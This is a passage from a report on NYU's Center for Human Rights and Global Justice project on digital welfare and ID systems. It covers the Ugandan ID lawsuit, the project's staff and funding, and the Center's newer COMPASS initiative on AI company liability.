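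The case drew on the 2021 study and on evidence from elsewhere. Reetika Khera, the economist who had traced the inflated savings figure for Aadhaar, and the Kenyan lawyer Diana Gichengo gave expert affidavits. Tom Fisher of Privacy International gave another, on exclusion and discrimination in ID systems around the world, according to Privacy International's *ISER & Others v Attorney General of Uganda & Another*. After the first hearing, Biometric Update's *Ugandan digital ID on trial* reported that the government side denied that the system excluded people.

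Alston asked to submit an amicus brief here too. In its 32 pages, he argued that the government must meet a high burden of proof to justify any measure that shuts people out of public services. Under that standard, the government would have to defend the ID requirement even if nobody could say exactly how many people it had excluded. Justice Boniface Wamala admitted the brief on 24 March 2023 over the objections of the Attorney General and NIRA. The judge said that the benefits of Alston's intervention outweighed any opposition from the parties, according to the Center's *Prominent human rights expert admitted as amicus curiae in groundbreaking legal challenge*. The court also admitted a joint brief on privacy and free expression from Access Now, Article 19 and CIPESA, an African technology policy organisation. The government had accused those three groups of bias, according to CIPESA (2023).

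These rulings let the outside experts take part but did not decide whether the ID requirement was lawful. The parties were due back in court on 5 April 2023, and no final judgment has been found since. In July 2026, Unwanted Witness's list of petitions and rulings included a Q&A about the case but no decision. The case may still be pending, or it may have ended without much publicity.

The requirement is still in force. In its statement *Centre Human Rights in Uganda’s Digital National Identification System* (16 September 2026), ISER cited the 2021 study and again asked for alternative forms of identification, but did not mention the lawsuit. It welcomed NIRA's mass enrolment drive, launched in May 2025, which had registered about 6.4 million new people out of a target of 17.2 million. Another 10 million people remained unregistered. That figure may include children, so it is not comparable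 with the 2021 estimates for adults.

NIRA also had 5.4 million printed cards that nobody had collected. Its director blamed a shortage of permanent staff after temporary workers' contracts ended, according to The Independent (Kampala)'s *Uganda* (2026). The study had described this problem five years earlier, when the minister's figures implied that about three million printed cards had not reached their owners.

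The project's advice on the new system had little visible effect. In July 2024, before the enrolment drive, the project, ISER and the Health Equity and Policy Initiative published five recommendations, including one for a comprehensive human rights impact assessment, in the Center's *Seizing the opportunity to improve Uganda’s national digital ID system* (2024). ISER was still asking for that assessment in September 2026. NIRA has since brought registration closer to communities, as ISER had wanted, but the government already had its own reason to hold a drive, since millions of cards were about to expire.

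### Serbia and the comparison of lawsuits

In November 2022 the project gave Serbia's Constitutional Court a legal opinion on the Social Card law, which automated and digitised parts of the country's social protection system. The opinion covered international human rights law and the law of other countries. The Center lists it among its court submissions but does not report the outcome.

The project also brought together people from different lawsuits. *Contesting the Foundations of Digital Public Infrastructure* (Cioffi, Adelmant and colleagues, 2023) compares legal challenges to digital platforms in Uganda, Serbia, Kenya and Mexico, and was written with people from the organisations that had brought them. The litigants argued that governments had ignored the harm to marginalised groups, and that this harm was out of proportion to the promised benefits. The comparison is useful to lawyers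 preparing similar cases, but it is written from the claimants' side.

### Work with activists and policy bodies

The project did much of its other work with people who were new to the subject. In early 2021 it held workshops on exclusion from digital ID with the UN Economic Commission for Africa and the Open Society Justice Initiative. Activists came from twelve African countries, and many worked on health, education or social protection. They compared experiences, heard from outside experts and discussed what they could do. The Center reports that the activists found common ground, but does not trace any later campaign or policy change to the workshops.

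In September 2023 the project and Amnesty International's Algorithmic Accountability Lab held an online session for 50 participants from civil society organisations around the world. Participants thought debates about AI regulation paid too much attention to private companies and possible future threats, and too little to how governments were already using AI. They wanted specific rules for areas such as health and social security. They also said that Serbia's Social Card system had excluded thousands of people from benefits, which suggests that the problem at issue in the Serbian case had persisted.

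The project's most technical work was for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was revising its Digital Identity Guidelines. In April 2023 the project and Temple University's Institute for Law, Innovation & Technology commented on the draft. They asked NIST to define key terms more clearly, give better guidance on the risks of biometrics, and explain how people could challenge mistakes and get redress. They also suggested ways to check for unfair effects throughout the life of an ID system. Two months later the project published a short guide to help grassroots groups comment on technical standards. The Center doesn't say which of its suggestions NIST accepted.

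## Staff, funding and place in the Center's technology programme

### Who ran the project

The people who appear most often in the project's publications and events are van Veen, its founder; Victoria Adelmant, who succeeded him as director; and Katelyn Cioffi, a senior research scholar.

Adelmant came from Alston's staff. According to a course directory, Coursalytics' *Victoria Adelmant*, she was his research assistant in 2019 and 2020 and became a research scholar at NYU in 2020. Such directories can get dates wrong, but other evidence is consistent with these. In December 2020 she wrote up an interview about Australia's cashless debit card for the project in *Digital Paternalism* (Adelmant, 2020), and she was not listed as director in the byline. By early 2021 she was interviewing guests alongside van Veen.

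Adelmant most likely became director in 2022, though no announcement has turned up. Maastricht University's *Theo van Boven Lecture 2025* gives 2019 to 2022 as van Veen's years as director. Adelmant's byline already calls her director on a post about Britain's online identity service dated 30 March 2021, the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Marketizing the digital state*, but someone at the Center probably edited it later. Van Veen's byline must have been edited too, because it describes him as director "(2019-2022)" on a post published a week before hers (van Veen, 2021). Adelmant held an intermediate post as research scholar and adjunct professor, according to an undated profile, OpenGlobalRights' *Victoria Adelmant*.

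Van Veen's post gives some idea of how he saw the project's job. He and Adelmant had just run a two-day workshop on Universal Credit for nearly 50 people, including civil servants, digital designers, philosophers and welfare advisers. He noticed that officials now revised the software constantly and sometimes changed the law to suit it, rather than passing a law, writing the regulations and then building a system to match. Lawyers risked becoming "dinosaurs" in meetings full of technologists. Van Veen wanted human rights lawyers to help design welfare systems as well as challenge them afterwards.

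Cioffi's title comes from another undated profile, OpenGlobalRights' *Katelyn Cioffi*. She was one of nine people who researched and drafted the Uganda study. Three were from the Center: Cioffi, van Veen and Adam Ray, a law student who had been chief financial officer of the concert-listings company Songkick. The other six worked for ISER and Unwanted Witness, and Cioffi and colleagues credit nine more researchers in Uganda. The project could take on a study of that size because its partners supplied most of the people. Cioffi later worked closely with Adelmant, including on the comparison of lawsuits in August 2023 and the interview about Jordan that November.

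Van Veen has worked on climate change and human rights since 2023. He is one of the lawyers in the Dutch case that Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, brought against Shell. Adelmant taught at NYU until 2024 and directed the project until 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Victoria Adelmant*. She is now finishing a doctorate at Oxford on rights and remedies in the digital state. It is unclear where Cioffi works now, and the Center does not seem to have named a new director.

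### Funding

The project's two documented funders are the Open Society Foundations and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. Cioffi and colleagues thanked both for making the Uganda study possible. Their acknowledgement covers only that study and gives no amounts. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice names no funder on its web page about the 2022 World Bank primer. No budget for the project or full list of its donors has turned up.

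The funders' own records include one Omidyar Network grant to New York University, approved in August 2023, with the United States as its geographic focus. The entry gives no purpose, and NYU is a very large university, so the money may have had nothing to do with the project. Omidyar's list runs to March 2024 and covers only grants that were current then, so it could easily omit a grant for the Uganda research, which ended in 2021.

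The Ford Foundation published more detail about its larger grants to the Center:

| Funder | Amount | Period | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation | $630,000 | January 2020 to May 2022 | Program on Poverty, Inequality and Human Rights |
| Ford Foundation | $500,000 | May 2022 to June 2025 | Program on Inequality, Privatization and Public Goods |
| Ford Foundation | $250,000 | September 2023 to August 2025 | Future of Rights and Governance Program (FORGE) |
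| Omidyar Network | $50,000 | Approved August 2023 | Not stated |

Of the three Ford grants to the Center, the first is the most likely to have helped the project. Ford approved $500,000 in March 2020, shortly before Alston left his UN post, and added $130,000 in October 2021. The grant was partly meant to follow up "the work of the UN Special Rapporteur", which included the digital welfare state. Some of the money may have paid for the project, but Ford does not mention the project by name. The other two grants went to different programmes at the Center, so the total of $1.38 million would be a misleading figure for the project's income.

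Omidyar Network also supports ID4D, the initiative that the project criticised in its primer. The World Bank names it as a funder of ID4D alongside the Gates Foundation and the British, French and Norwegian governments or their aid agencies. Omidyar Network lists a $2 million grant to the Bank, approved in December 2019, but doesn't say whether it was for ID4D. In November 2022 it approved a grant of the same size to the UN Economic Commission for Africa, which had helped run the project's workshops on digital ID the year before.

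Omidyar Network deliberately funded both sides. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Anderson and Odhiambo, who worked there, explained that it balanced its work with African institutions against support for civil society groups, including CIPESA, which later joined the Ugandan case. They also announced a grant to Namati, a legal empowerment organisation working with Kenyan groups against exclusion and discrimination in the country's new ID system. They thought civil society should have a central role in designing any identification programme.

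Omidyar Network wanted better digital ID and invested $45 million in what it called "Good ID", according to Biometric Update's *Omidyar Network reflects on Good ID initiative, outlines future plans*. The project was more sceptical of digital ID, and its primer listed foundations among the promoters, so it was willing to criticise organisations like Omidyar Network, one of its own funders. Funding may still have affected its choice of subjects, but nothing indicates that Omidyar Network shaped its findings.

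Omidyar Network later decided to move from digital ID to broader questions about technology and capitalism. Its last Good ID grant was due to expire in 2025, the year Adelmant stopped directing the project. There is no evidence that the two events were connected.

### One part of a wider programme

The Center's technology work began before the project. From 2017 to 2020, NYU's Global Justice Clinic worked with Amnesty International and others at NYU on ways to establish legal accountability for state surveillance of human rights defenders. The welfare project, Transformer States and Everyone Counts followed. By August 2026, the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice listed all of these alongside initiatives on policy engagement, the environmental harm of digital government and governments' use of AI.

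In practice the initiatives overlap. The project's staff hosted Transformer States. The comments to NIST on identity standards appear under Everyone Counts, but they are also part of the policy work, which the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice directs at the UN, the World Bank, national governments and standards bodies. The Center lists other examples of this work. In August 2021 it backed an open letter urging international actors in Afghanistan to secure people's identity and biometric data. That autumn it raised its concerns about exclusion from digital ID at the civil society forum of the World Bank's annual meetings. In January 2022 it answered a White House request for information about biometric technology.

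The environmental initiative, launched in 2023, was a bigger departure. Most of the project's earlier criticism concerned people whom a system excluded, misjudged or watched. Even if a government fixed those faults, the system would still use electricity, water and equipment. It may also harm people who live near a data centre but have never used the benefits system it supports. The Center argues that governments ignore this environmental harm when they adopt digital technology, but its short description does not estimate the scale.

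The initiative on AI is closer to the original project because it concerns AI that governments deploy. Participants in the project's 2023 session with Amnesty International had asked for more attention to this subject. The initiative combines research, events and policy work with a community of practice.

The Center now describes the welfare project largely in the past tense, as work that "advanced a global debate" on human rights and technology. It uses the present tense for Everyone Counts, the policy work and the initiatives on AI and the environment. Since the project also has no known director, it is probably much less active under its own name than it was in 2023. But the Center has not announced that the project has closed, and parts of its work may continue under the other headings.

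### COMPASS and the turn to AI companies

The first item in the programme is now COMPASS, the Commons on Machines, Policy, Automation, and Society, which the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice called "a new initiative" in May 2026. César Rodríguez-Garavito, an NYU law professor, directs it. By the time of the Center's *MOTH Festival of Ideas & FORGE Gathering 2025*, he also chaired the Center, as Alston had before him.

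At first the Center described COMPASS very broadly. It used the word "machines" in the name to stress that people build AI systems as tools, which should serve human and planetary well-being. The Center wanted to study the effects of these systems on everything from jobs and warfare to attention and relationships. It also promised to make the results freely available and to include grassroots organisations and people from the Global South.

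By late November 2026, COMPASS had added more specific legal commitments. According to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Commons on Machines, Policy, Automation, and Society*, COMPASS starts from the position that the law should hold companies accountable for their AI products and not treat AI systems as legal persons. It also holds that companies should have to design models to keep the difference between machines and people clear.

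The first two commitments support each other. A legal person, such as a corporation, can own property, make contracts and be sued. If an AI system had that status, its developer might argue that the system was responsible for the harm it caused, and injured people could be left with a claim against a defendant that had no money. Denying AI systems legal personhood removes that defence, although a court would still have to decide which company was at fault, such as the developer or a business that had adapted the model.

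The Center lists the legal status of AI among the subjects COMPASS studies, but COMPASS already starts from a position on it. Its research may therefore be more useful for working out how to apply that position than for testing whether it is right.

COMPASS says that its funding and publications are independent of industry, which is important because it wants to make companies liable. It does not name its funders in that description or say whether "industry" would include a philanthropic firm built on a technology fortune, such as Omidyar Network. Staff from the Open Society Foundations moderated two panels at its first conference, but that does not show that the foundations fund COMPASS.

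The conference, "AI Rights and Wrongs: Law, Power, and Accountability", took place on 23 October 2026. Catherine Sharkey of NYU moderated a panel with two other liability law scholars, Mark Geistfeld and Gerhard Wagner, and with Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law. The historian Jill Lepore also took part. Alston joined a panel with Diana Baptista of the Latin American Observatory of Data Centers and Mandy DeRoche of the environmental law group Earthjustice. Alston is the clearest personal link between COMPASS and the welfare project, but his session was probably about the environment, judging by the other panellists.

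The welfare project had looked at companies too, mostly as government contractors. Adelmant's 2021 post was about Verify, which the British government intended as a single way to prove one's identity online. Government technologists wrote the software, then paid private companies to check users' identities. The government accredited seven companies, including Barclays and the credit agency Experian. Almost all withdrew, and the two still open to new users after April 2020 relied on the same underlying technology. The government had spent over £200 million, but only 29 per cent of Universal Credit claimants could use Verify, and those who failed often waited longer for their money. Adelmant mainly blamed the government, which had assumed a market would emerge and carried most of the risk when it did not.

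South Africa's problem was that it could not replace the contractor that paid its social grants. The Constitutional Court found the 2012 contract invalid because the social grants agency had awarded it irregularly, but let it continue because the agency could not yet pay people without the company. When the post office took over in 2018, the number of places where people could collect grants fell from 10,000 to 1,740. Holding the company liable for unlawful deductions could have compensated some recipients, but it would not have given the state its own payment system.

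COMPASS can address harms that the older project was not set up to study, such as those from a commercial chatbot used at home. Its emphasis on company liability is less helpful when a government's own rules cause the harm. For example, suing a software supplier would not have changed the policy behind robo-debt. COMPASS's remit includes algorithmic decision-making, so it could take up benefits systems. But social protection is not among the main issues it lists, and that subject fits more naturally within the Center's separate work on governments' use of AI.
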